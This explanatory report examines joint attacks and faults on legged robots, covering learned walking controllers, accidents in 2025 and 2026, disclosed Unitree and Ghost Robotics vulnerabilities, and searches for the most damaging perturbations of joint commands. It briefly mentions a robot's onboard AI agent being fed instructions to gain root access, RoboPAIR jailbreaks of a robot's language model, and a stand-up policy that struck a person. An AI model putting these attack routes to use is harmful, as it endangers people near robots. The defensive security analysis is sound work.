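# Attacks on the joint actuators of legged robots, and what a defence must show before deployment

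## How a legged robot walks and what happens when it falls

Most legged robots are either quadrupeds, which have four legs and are often about the size of a dog, or humanoids, which walk on two. Quadrupeds already do industrial inspection, military reconnaissance, search and rescue, and work with hazardous materials, according to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026). Many humanoids work as performers in shopping malls, museums and amusement parks. Each joint that moves independently counts as one degree of freedom. A typical quadruped has twelve motor-driven joints, three per leg. A joint's actuator consists of the motor, gearbox and drive electronics that move it.

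In many recent legged robots, a neural network commands all the actuators together, dozens of times a second. A bad motor command lasting a fraction of a second makes a wheeled robot swerve a little, but it may make a walking robot fall over. Bad commands can come from worn or overheated hardware, or from an intruder who alters them, which is called a joint attack. How much harm a joint attack could do depends on how these robots stay upright and on what happens to people nearby when one falls.

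### From sensor readings to motor torque

A walking robot repeats one short cycle, which starts with measurements. An encoder on each joint gives the joint's angle and speed, and an inertial measurement unit in the trunk (a package of gyroscopes and accelerometers) gives the body's rotation and the direction of gravity. Software on the robot adds the speed and turning rate the operator requested, plus the control network's previous output. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined two networks for quadrupeds. One takes only 48 numbers: three for the operator's command, three for the direction of gravity, six for the velocity of the body, and twelve each for joint angles, joint speeds and previous joint targets. It receives no measurements of the terrain, whereas the other network also takes 208 samples of the height of the surrounding ground.

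The learned policy is the neural network that receives these numbers and outputs one number per joint. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to walk in a human style, the network does this 50 times a second on every robot platform. The software calculates each joint's target angle by multiplying the output by a fixed factor and adding the joint's normal standing angle.

A target angle is not yet a force. A second, faster loop, the PD controller (for proportional-derivative), turns it into a motor torque:

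torque = kp × (target angle − angle) − kd × (joint speed)

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, with kp as its stiffness. The second works like a damper that resists motion in either direction. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) uses this formula on a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree Robotics. The network commands the 12 of the robot's 27 joints that are needed for walking.

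The target angle set by a walking policy is in effect a torque command. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a survey, points out that the joint never reaches the target during the motion. An ordinary industrial position controller follows a planned path with very stiff gains, whereas a walking policy sets its targets some way beyond where the joint will end up, because the gap produces the torque. If someone shifts the target by a small amount, the torque changes at once by kp times that amount, whatever the joint is doing. With an illustrative stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, a shift of 0.1 radian (a little under six degrees) adds or removes 4 newton-metres, as long as the motor has torque to spare. The error lasts until the network's next output.

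The PD loop works from each target until the policy sends the next one, so the duration depends on the policy's update rate. *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023) gives typical rates of 30 to 100 updates a second for the policy and 500 to 2,000 for the PD loop. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) uses rates of 50 and 500, so the PD loop runs ten times on each target, over 20 milliseconds. Its policy runs on the robot's own computer and sends targets to the PD loop as messages between programs.

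Some robots skip the PD controller. In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network that outputs joint torques directly at a high rate, and used it to make a real quadruped cross varied terrain. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this on a real quadruped before. They also found that it withstood large pushes better than a network that commands positions. The 2023 work on bipeds also used direct torque control. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that fixed values of kp and kd make a robot less compliant and need a lot of tuning for each robot and task. Direct torque control avoids these problems, but the network has to run faster. The 2025 paper tries a compromise in which the network chooses the stiffness along with the angle.

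Some controllers are hybrids. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), the network sets references 100 times a second for the body's motion, the forces at the feet and where the feet should land. A conventional controller uses an explicit model of the robot's mechanics to compute joint commands from these references 500 times a second. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy* (2025) keeps the PD formula but adds a torque calculated in advance from the planned ground forces.

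These differences change the effect of a tampered value. On a torque-commanding robot, an altered command reaches the motor unchanged, with no spring or damper in between. On a hybrid, an attacker who can alter only the network's output may have to get past a model-based controller. But all these designs send a final command to each actuator, and an attacker who can rewrite that command has the same power over all of them.

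### How the network learns to walk

Nobody writes the rules by which a learned policy walks. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error: the network tries outputs, a program scores the result at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that higher scores become more likely. Formally, training looks for the weights that maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

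where r is the score, or reward, at each time step and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers use the reward to specify the behaviour they want. The humanoid network on the H1-2 learned by copying an expert policy, whose own training was fairly typical. The expert was rewarded for matching the requested velocity and received penalties meant to keep its motion regular. Further constraints covered contacts, joint limits and gait style, and an episode ended early if the robot's base touched something it shouldn't. Other projects also penalise abrupt changes in the outputs and high joint accelerations. Training starts in simulation, because a real robot would break long before it learned anything. The H1-2 expert trained in 4,096 simulated copies in parallel, for roughly 300 million steps in total. At 50 steps a second, that is about 70 days of continuous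 walking.

Simulators get many details wrong, including friction, exact masses and delays in the electronics. A network trained in one fixed simulation would tend to rely on those errors and then stumble on a real floor. The usual remedy is domain randomization. The simulator randomly varies these quantities, adds noise to the sensor readings and pushes the robot, so the network has to learn a gait that works across the whole range of conditions. This works well enough that much of the field depends on it.

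Training maximises an expected value, which is an average over the conditions the simulator draws at random. If a sequence of small errors topples the robot but almost never comes up in those draws, it barely changes the average, so training does little to correct the weakness. Shi and colleagues argue that random noise is not enough to uncover a controller's subtle weaknesses, and they report that policies trained with domain randomization remain vulnerable.

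Engineers can find at least some of these weaknesses by reading an older, model-based controller, because its equations of motion and limits are written down and they can check which ones a given situation violates. A trained network contains only layers of numerical weights that produce its behaviour together, so no single weight stands for "the left knee is weak, lean right". Shi and colleagues describe these controllers as black boxes even to their developers, who find it hard to predict when the controllers will fail. Claims about what a learned policy does under a bad joint command therefore have to rest mainly on tests, so the quality of those tests matters a great deal.

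### Why one bad joint disturbs the whole body

A robot with twelve actuators can sometimes compensate for one bad joint with the other eleven. But all the joints act on the same body, so an error in one changes what the others must do.

A foot pushes on the ground with a force that depends on the torques in all the joints of its leg. A standing quadruped of 50 kg weighs about 490 newtons, so each foot carries a little over 120. When it trots, it stands on one diagonal pair of legs while the other pair swings forward, so each foot on the ground has to carry about 245 newtons. If a weak actuator reduces the force at one of those feet by a fifth, about 50 newtons, the body starts to sink and tip towards that corner. The diagonally opposite leg then pushes too hard for balance, and the two swinging feet will land earlier or later than planned. The network therefore has to change the commands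 for joints that are working properly.

When a robot has only two small feet on the ground, the forces at those feet cannot turn its body about the line that joins them. If the robot begins to tip sideways over that line, it mostly has to wait for the other pair of feet to land in the right place. An error just after a footfall therefore has longer to grow than the same error just before the next one. The problem is worse for humanoids because they spend much of every stride on a single foot, though a broad sole helps.

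Sabouri describes the same dependence on stride phase using the support polygon, the area enclosed by the feet on the ground. This area shrinks while legs are swinging, and a newly placed foot may slip just as it takes weight. An attacker who could recognise these moments, for instance from video of the robot walking, would need a smaller disturbance to bring it down. Sabouri also writes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a quadruped on a staircase miss the switch from swing to stance and tumble. The effect depends on where the delay occurs. Within the balancing loop, 50 milliseconds is a long time, equal to two and a half outputs of a 50 Hz policy. If the policy runs on the robot's own computer, a late message from the operator delays only the request to walk faster or turn, and the robot keeps balancing.

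### Faults, joint attacks and other disturbances

An actuator fault is an accidental loss or distortion of an actuator's output, such as when a motor weakens or a joint locks or hangs limp. A joint attack is a deliberate change to the commands or torques of a robot's actuators, chosen to make the robot fail. Both enter the control cycle after the network has produced its output, whereas false sensor readings and false operator commands are inputs that the network processes.

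| Where the error enters | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The estimate of the body's tilt drifts | An intruder feeds in a false tilt |
| Operator's command | The operator presses the wrong control | An intruder sends a forged speed command |
| Joint commands or torques | Actuator fault: a motor overheats or a gearbox jams | Joint attack: an intruder alters the target angles |
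| The robot's body | Somebody stumbles into it | Somebody shoves it to make it fall |

Where an attack enters matters because a network can learn to discount an implausible sensor reading, but it cannot control what happens to its output. Its inputs include the previous joint targets as it computed them, so if something changes a target on the way to the motor, the only trace is a joint that moves differently from what the target implied.

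Much of the published work on attacking walking robots concerns the other rows of the table. Shi and colleagues attacked the sensor readings, the operator's commands and the forces on the body, but not the joints. They mention one earlier study that searched for damaging joint torques, but object that it used a simplified simulated creature, the "Ant", with no test on a real robot, and that extreme joint torque failures are uncommon in practice. The point about rarity is fair for accidents but much weaker for deliberate attacks, because how often motors fail on their own doesn't limit what an intruder can do with them. Their decision to ignore joint encoder errors because modern encoders are very accurate has the same weakness.

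A fault and an attack can briefly produce the same signals in the control loop, but they may differ over a few strides. Overheating and wear tend to build up or persist, and they often affect one joint. An attacker can disturb several joints together, reverse the direction of the disturbance at every step, act only during the vulnerable phase of the stride, and stop before anybody examines the robot. Testing whether a robot can walk reliably with one dead motor is therefore useful for measuring fault tolerance, but it doesn't show that the robot can withstand an attack.

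### The energy in a moving or falling robot

A 50 kg quadruped moving at 3 metres per second has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 225 joules. Sabouri compares this to a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres, and considers it enough to cause severe injury in an uncontrolled collision.

A humanoid can be dangerous even when standing still, because its raised mass releases energy if it falls. Unitree's G1, the small humanoid in many of the accident reports, weighs 35 kg, stands 1.3 metres tall and has 23 to 43 joint motors depending on the version, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*. A body of mass m releases an energy of mgh when its centre of mass drops by a height h. For a 35 kg robot and a drop of 0.7 metres, this is 35 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 240 joules, slightly more than the running quadruped carries. A drop of 0.7 metres is a high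 estimate for a robot of the G1's height, so 240 joules is near the most that a fall on level ground can release. Larger robots can release much more. Unitree's H2 stands 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kg, according to UNN's *Chinese Unitree robot attacked dancers during a performance in Beijing*, and would release roughly 620 joules if its centre of mass dropped 0.9 metres.

The energy of an impact is only a rough guide to injury, which also depends heavily on whether the person is hit by a flat back or a metal foot, and on the shoulder or in a child's face. A fall is over in about a second, while a motor can keep putting energy into a limb for as long as it has power. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* mentions a whistleblower at the American humanoid company Figure AI who described a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and punched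 a deep gash into a refrigerator's stainless steel door.

### Why switching it off can make things worse

Most machinery can be made safe after a dangerous malfunction by cutting the power. A saw or conveyor stops, and an industrial arm stays put once its brakes engage. For these machines, "off" is a safe state, meaning a condition they can reach and hold without endangering anyone.

A walking robot's legs hold its body up only because the motors keep producing torque. The robot must also constantly correct its balance, using control loops that Sabouri says run 100 to 1,000 times a second. If the torque drops to zero, the knees fold and the robot falls, unless the joints have brakes or a lot of friction. An object in free fall covers 0.7 metres in 0.38 seconds, and a collapsing robot is not much slower. Sabouri therefore lists the emergency stop among the safety measures that don't transfer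 from industrial arms to quadrupeds, and notes that it may add to the harm, depending on gait, terrain and speed.

Leaving the power on is also risky, as the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức explains in *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng*, a report on an accident in a Russian shop. If the motors stay live so that the robot can recover its posture, but the control software is malfunctioning, the limbs keep moving with considerable energy among the people trying to help.

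Whether to cut the power depends on where the robot is. Cutting it is the better choice if the robot is hanging from a frame or already thrashing on the floor. If the robot is on a staircase above somebody or standing next to a child, cutting the power drops it on them. Ideally, the robot would then lower itself under control before going limp, but this requires about a second of working actuators, which an attack on the joints takes away.

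### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

There is little documentation of accidents involving legged robots, and it consists mostly of press reports about videos. None of the cases below includes evidence of an attack, and several have reported causes unrelated to an attack.

The worst injury came from an operator's mistake. On 12 November 2025 a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, in the Chinese province of Hubei. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei* (2026). A museum official said that the staff member steering the robot by remote control had misjudged the safe distance and operated it incorrectly. Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) later reported in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026) that the robot was a Unitree machine, that staff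 were running a test rehearsal of a show not yet open to the public, and that the family had accepted a settlement. The explanation comes from parties with an interest in the matter, but it is specific and blames their own employee. In the table's terms, this was an accident in the operator's command, and every joint may have worked correctly.

In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked its own teleoperator. The company told the press that the buyer had written the "combat" routine and that Unitree had supplied only the hardware. In March 2026, a dancing robot at a show in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm as it spun round. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this to the robot failing to detect the child and continuing its routine. The source is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are AI-generated.

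In other cases, the reported fault was in the balancing software. In the spring of 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, thrashing while it hung from a test frame in a Chinese factory. Heise online's *Malfunction* reports that the engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes what appears to be the same event to badly tuned rebalancing algorithms. This is mechanically plausible, because corrections don't have their usual effect when the feet are off the floor, and a controller that keeps correcting will produce wild motion. Cutting the power was the right response here because the frame held the robot up.

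A G1 that lost its balance at a show in China in February 2026 had no frame. A man, apparently its operator, tried to catch it, and the robot thrashed on the ground and bloodied his nose. Judging from footage, Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival company Booster Robotics, blamed a policy trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. This is an informed guess, but it fits how reinforcement learning works. If training rewards getting up and the simulation includes no people near the robot, the network is never penalised for hitting someone.

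In April 2026, a humanoid robot unexpectedly grabbed a student during a dance at a university sports event in Xi'an, without injuring her. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to radio interference from drones. If this is right, the cause was accidental interference with the communication link, which someone could also jam deliberately. This risk is separate from the security flaws of particular products.

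The clearest hint of hardware trouble comes from a G1 that staff carried down Mount Tai on a stretcher on 2 November 2026, after it overheated during a climbing competition with more than 3,100 steps. In *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*, de Boer (2026) stresses that nobody has said which part got too hot. It could have been the actuators, the battery or the computer, so even this is only a possible actuator fault. Eleven days earlier, a new Unitree humanoid, the H2-X, fell after a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) gives no technical cause.

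In the remaining cases, the cause is unknown. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and an elderly spectator ended up on the floor with soft-tissue injuries, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). No report explains why it left the path. On 1 June 2026, a robot doing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach, and the AI Incident Database records that the exact cause was not established. In September 2026, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands during a demonstration, a serious failure for any safety plan that relies on the remote control. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that neither the authorities nor the developers have announced a cause. There is also no official explanation for why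 the Russian shop robot flailed at a customer after he pushed it.

Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) concludes that most documented incidents come from software or calibration faults. That is probably true, but on video a joint attack would look much like a badly tuned controller, and the reports rarely describe anyone examining the robot's logs. There is no sign of an intruder in the unexplained accidents, but nothing indicates that anyone checked for one. The research literature has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

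## How an outsider can reach the joints of a robot in service

There was no evidence of an intruder in any of the accidents of 2025 and 2026, but security researchers have repeatedly broken into legged robots, mostly those made by Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, says researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Other manufacturers' robots may have fewer known flaws only because fewer people have looked for them.

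### Where the robots are

Quadrupeds are in more regular use than humanoids. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged quadruped made by the American company Ghost Robotics, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). In Britain, Nottinghamshire Police had begun testing Unitree's Go2 quadruped by September 2025. China's People's Liberation Army has also deployed Unitree robots, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*.

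*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) notes that Unitree's G1 humanoid costs about $20,000 and that research labs and universities increasingly use robots of this kind. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that some police departments have the G1 too. When *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) described the market, even the most successful companies had placed only small numbers of humanoids in industry, in carefully controlled pilot projects. Tesla planned to build 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many were put to work. Analysts thought that meaningful use in workplaces and public spaces might be a decade away. The accidents at shows and in shops suggest that the public is meeting humanoids well before factories use them widely.

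### From the radio link to the motors

A legged robot usually has several wireless links: Bluetooth for the first set-up, Wi-Fi for the operator's app and the video, and often a connection to the manufacturer's servers. The Vision 60 also accepts connections over the mobile phone network, according to ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025). Each link ends at a program on one of the robot's computers. Research robots often carry a companion computer for cameras, speech and the owner's software, connected by an internal network to the locomotion computer, which runs the walking policy. That computer sends joint targets or torques to the motor drives, the circuit boards that regulate the current in each motor.

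On the G1, little separates the radio from the walking software. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that one master program supervises 26 services, including those for Bluetooth, voice and motion. A service called ai_sport used about one and a half processor cores. Its name and processor use suggest that it is the walking controller. The services exchange unencrypted messages, which anyone on the robot's local network can read. These messages include the robot's measurements of its own body, so an intruder could read the phase of the stride directly instead of judging it from video.

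Their brief is uneven. It ranks the G1's security as the most mature the team has seen in a commercial robot. A comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, but the text describes encryption keys that are identical on every unit. The brief also recommends the kind of AI-run defence that Alias Robotics develops. The observations about services and messages don't depend on these claims or the recommendation.

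An intruder with root access (full administrative control) on the locomotion computer can rewrite joint commands just before the computer sends them to the drives. The effect on the joints depends on the drives' firmware (built-in software), which may cap the current or shut down an overheated motor.

Researchers have published little about attacks on the motor drives of legged robots or the wiring that leads to them. Sabouri gathered 130 publications on the security of quadrupeds and related machines, and counts only a handful of directly applicable experimental studies. The four he names concern remote control over a delayed link, UniPwn (a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree robots), the flaws in Ghost Robotics' software, and RoboPAIR, a method for getting a robot's language model to carry out forbidden actions. None is chiefly about the drives or their wiring. The work on industrial arms is older.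 According to Mayoral-Vilches, Quarta and colleagues found firmware backdoors and ways to bypass the login in an industrial robot controller in 2017. For legged robots, interference with the drives or the internal wiring is still at an early stage of laboratory research, and nobody can yet say how hard it would be on a given product.

### Flaws that give full control

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth service that owners use to first connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. It gives an attacker within radio range root access. NVD (2025), the US government's catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CVE-2025-35027 and includes the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add the R1 humanoid. The flaw affects both two-legged and four-legged robots because all Unitree models use firmware derived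 from the same codebase. The robots also shared the same encryption keys, so a hijacked robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and take them over.

It is unclear whether Unitree has fixed UniPwn. Makris and Finisterre first wrote to the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, published the following May, Posch (2026) described how Benn Jordan had run his own commands on a Unitree quadruped through its Wi-Fi settings, apparently using the same weakness, though that robot may have had old firmware. In September 2026, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a press report that independent researchers had not documented any public patch, and that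 the login design behind UniPwn was still in production firmware.

The last part fits poorly with what another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the ordinary G1. Laflamme had to obtain a key specific to one robot, whereas UniPwn relied on keys shared across the whole fleet. Unitree had therefore probably changed the design on that model, though his finding is no evidence about whether it also changed the Go2, B2 or H1.

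Laflamme published his own attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It gives an attacker root access to the G1 EDU's locomotion computer either from the robot's local network (CVE-2026-76639) or from Bluetooth range without pairing (CVE-2026-76640). Xakep reports that the flaws affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and that Laflamme reproduced them on four robots. He also used one hijacked G1 to take over a second, but only with two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far such an infection would spread through a warehouse.

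Unitree handled this disclosure much better than the previous one. The Bluetooth route had depended on a Unitree cloud service that released a robot's key to any customer who asked. In July 2026 the company made the service check who owned the robot, and it later paid Laflamme a reward. An attacker using this route now needs an account tied to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The ownership check doesn't affect the local-network route, which needs a firmware fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed version on 28 August. By 4 December, Modern Robotics had reported, citing Laflamme, that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this himself. A G1 EDU with current firmware is probably protected, but one that its owner never updated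 still has the local-network flaw.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws that let an attacker run programs on the Go2, one of them with root access and no login. The flaws are CVE-2026-27509, in version 1.1.7, and CVE-2026-27510, in version 1.1.11. In both demonstrations, the planted program stayed on the robot and ran when somebody pressed a combination of buttons on the ordinary remote control, so an intruder could be gone long before then.

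These attacks begin near the robot or on its network, but others work from much further away. At the 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained root access by feeding instructions to the robot's onboard AI agent. It isn't clear whether Unitree's cloud fix of July 2026 closes the route they used.

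The older Go1 quadruped had a remote-access service that could be used without breaking into the robot itself. Makris discovered the service and calls it a backdoor. Sabouri identifies it as CloudSail, a tunnel that kept robots permanently connected to servers without the operator's knowledge. IEEE Spectrum mentions the Go1 case only briefly and reports no fix.

### Flaws that give only part of the control

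Most of the published flaws in the Vision 60 give an intruder the operator's controls. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the control app, found by Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio. The most serious, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), lets anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it, manage its sensors and trigger the emergency stop without logging in. The other two let an intruder join a session unnoticed beside the real operator, or cut the operator off. As of 4 December 2026, INCIBE knew of no fix, according to Modern Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) lists three earlier flaws in version 0.27.2. Campazas Vega and Álvarez Aparicio found two of them, and a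 team from the company Ethonshield found the third, which was critical.

Someone who holds the operator's controls cannot set a joint torque, because the walking controller still determines how the robot carries out each request. But they could walk the robot into a person or down a staircase, or press the emergency stop in mid-stride. If that stop cuts the motor power, the robot falls.

An attacker may also gain control of only the policy's output. Some projects run the neural network on a separate server, which sends actions to the robot over a network. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) describes a flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source toolkit for robot learning, that lets an attacker with network access take over this server, and with it the joint commands, without logging in. The flaw (CVE-2026-25874) affects versions up to 0.5.1. As of early June 2026, the developers had written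 a fix but had not released it in a stable version. LeRobot isn't specific to legged robots, but if a legged robot used the same arrangement, an intruder could alter its joint commands without accessing the robot's own computer.

Robot makers are slow to fix flaws in general, judging by a database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. The database opened on 2 December 2026 and contains 255 records specific to robots. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of them, about half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own assessment, not a count of proven attacks.

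### What intruders have done so far

The demonstrations of these flaws mostly show only that an intruder can gain access. The example program that Makris and Finisterre published reboots the robot. Laflamme lists tampering with the movement software and disabling collision detection among the things an intruder could do to a G1, but presents them only as possibilities.

In the most physical demonstration, which was staged, a hijacked humanoid knocked down a dummy. It shows that someone who breaks into a humanoid can use it to attack a person. But a robot has to keep its balance to strike, so the hijackers were using a working walking controller, not attacking the joints.

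As of early December 2026, no public source documents a joint attack on a legged robot in service. Mayoral-Vilches's September 2025 report quotes Surve and colleagues, who reviewed 89 studies and knew of no major documented cyberattack of any kind on a humanoid. Disclosures since then describe tests by researchers, not criminal attacks. A careful attack could have gone unrecorded, but the evidence that joint attacks are a danger currently comes from what researchers have shown to be possible.

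### Does an intruder with root access need a subtle attack?

Much of the research on joint attacks looks for the smallest errors in the motor commands that will topple a robot. One objection is that an intruder with root access doesn't need such small errors, because they can stop the walking program, set every torque to zero or drive the knees to their end stops. Even the published reboot would probably make a robot fall in mid-stride. Training a policy to stay upright when every joint command is wrong by up to 10 percent would not stop this intruder, who has no reason to stay within that limit and can replace the policy.

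This is a correct argument against relying on a robust policy to protect a hacked robot. Protection has to come from secure networks and signed firmware that keep intruders out, or from hardware that the locomotion computer cannot override. But small errors in the joint commands matter in several situations where nobody has unrestricted control.

An intruder with limited access might be able to insert false joint targets on a network but not block the genuine ones. If the policy updates 50 times a second, a new target arrives every 20 milliseconds. If each false target arrives 5 milliseconds before the next genuine one, the intruder controls the joint for only a quarter of the time. The average error is then a quarter of the error inserted, and its effect depends heavily on when it occurs in the stride. An intruder who controls the policy's output may face a similar restriction if a separate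 program rejects commands that differ too much from the previous ones.

An independent safeguard can restrict even an intruder with root access to small errors, but only if it limits the right quantity. A cap on torque prevents violent movements but not a collapse, because zero torque is within any cap. To prevent a collapse, the safeguard must compare each command with what the robot needs at that moment to stay up, and intervene if the two are far apart. Only small errors pass this check, so the size of error that a policy can withstand becomes relevant again.

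Staying unnoticed is another reason for an intruder to show restraint, but only if there is a record the intruder cannot reach. Somebody who wants to injure a particular person or discredit a manufacturer may prefer a fall that looks like the result of a worn gearbox. However, root access often includes the power to edit the logs, and on video a motor that cuts out for a third of a second looks like any other glitch. The G1 reports the torque and temperature of every joint to Unitree's servers, but only every 300 seconds. If each report captures a single instant, a disturbance that lasts one second has about a 1 in 300 chance of appearing in one, so even a crude attack on that robot would probably escape notice. A robot that recorded its joint torques continuously on protected storage would force the attacker to be more careful.

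In a third case, somebody in a repair shop or supply chain might tamper in advance with a robot's calibration, the stored numbers that relate a sensor's signal to the true joint angle. If an encoder reads too high by δ, the PD controller's torque is off by kp × δ at every instant. With the earlier illustrative stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, an offset of 0.05 radian (about three degrees) lowers the torque by 2 newton-metres. The policy receives the same false angle, so the tampering disturbs both the policy's input and the motor's torque. The offset has to be small, because the robot must pass its start-up checks and a test walk before it fails on a staircase or under load.

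Altered firmware can work normally until a chosen moment and then cut the torque. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an outsider could alter Unitree's update files and the robot would still trust them. This weakness appeared to affect every Unitree model on sale on 26 February 2026. At that time nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered file into the update process, but an intruder with root access might not need one.

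Finally, small errors in the joint commands matter even without an attacker, and for robots now in service this is the most persuasive reason to study them. A policy that stayed upright under every possible pattern of command errors up to 10 percent would also survive any fault that changed the commands by no more than that. No search can try every pattern, so a policy that survives a determined search has passed a hard test but hasn't been proven safe. If the search does make the robot fall, a similar accident may still be unlikely, because an overheating motor, for example, won't reverse six joints in time with the stride. Locked or limp joints produce errors far larger than 10 percent, so engineers have to test them separately.

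## How the most damaging joint perturbation is found

An attacker can alter the command to each joint by a different amount. Even if each joint's error could take only eleven values, from −10 to +10 percent in steps of two, a quadruped's twelve joints would allow about three trillion combinations. That is too many to simulate a walk for each, so the result depends on how well the search chooses which ones to try.

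*Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) compared three search methods on a simulated quadruped and humanoid. Much of the later evidence on joint attacks uses its formula.

### One multiplier for each joint

The attack multiplies each joint command by a constant. If the policy sends the command aᵢ to joint i, the joint receives

aᵢ′ = (1 + δᵢ) × aᵢ, where −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

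The relative error at joint i is δᵢ, and the perturbation bound ε is the largest error allowed at any joint. With ε = 0.5, a joint can receive anything from half to one and a half times its command. The errors differ between joints but stay the same for the whole walk. The most damaging perturbation is the set of errors that gives the lowest average reward, the score that the policy was trained to maximise.

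Otomo and colleagues keep the errors constant because a damaged or badly modelled actuator stays off by roughly the same factor over time, and they consider such actuators a likelier source of these errors than a malicious intruder. So although they call it an attack, they are looking for the worst actuator fault of a given size. An intruder who could rewrite the commands could apply the same factors with one multiplication per joint.

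This is a black-box attack. The search runs the policy and records the reward without using the network's internals, so it works on any kind of network. But the attacker still needs either a copy of the policy and a simulator of the robot, or a great deal of time with the robot itself.

### Three ways of searching

Otomo and colleagues judge each set of errors by the average reward over 100 simulated walks, because the starting position varies and the policy chooses its commands partly at random. If single walks typically differ from the mean by 1,000 points, an average of 100 walks is still off by about 100.

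Random search draws a set of errors, scores it, and draws another without using earlier results. It then keeps the set that lowered the reward most.

Numerical gradient descent starts with no errors. It nudges one joint's error at a time, records how the reward changes, and then moves all the errors together in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. For a robot with eight joints, each step needs nine scores, or 900 walks if each score is an average over 100 walks. Because the method measures only the local slope, it can settle on a weak attack when a far more damaging one exists elsewhere. A small nudge also changes the reward only slightly, so noise in the scores can easily hide the change.

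Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the differences between them. For a robot with two joints and a bound of 0.5, the best candidate so far might be (0.4, −0.2). The method picks two other candidates at random, say (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.2), and subtracts the second from the first to get (0.4, 0.1). It multiplies this difference by a random factor between 0.5 and 1, here 0.8, which gives (0.32, 0.08). Adding that to the best candidate gives (0.72, −0.12). Since 0.72 exceeds the bound, the method cuts it to 0.5, so the new candidate is (0.5, −0.12). It gives one joint 150 percent of its command and the other 88 percent.

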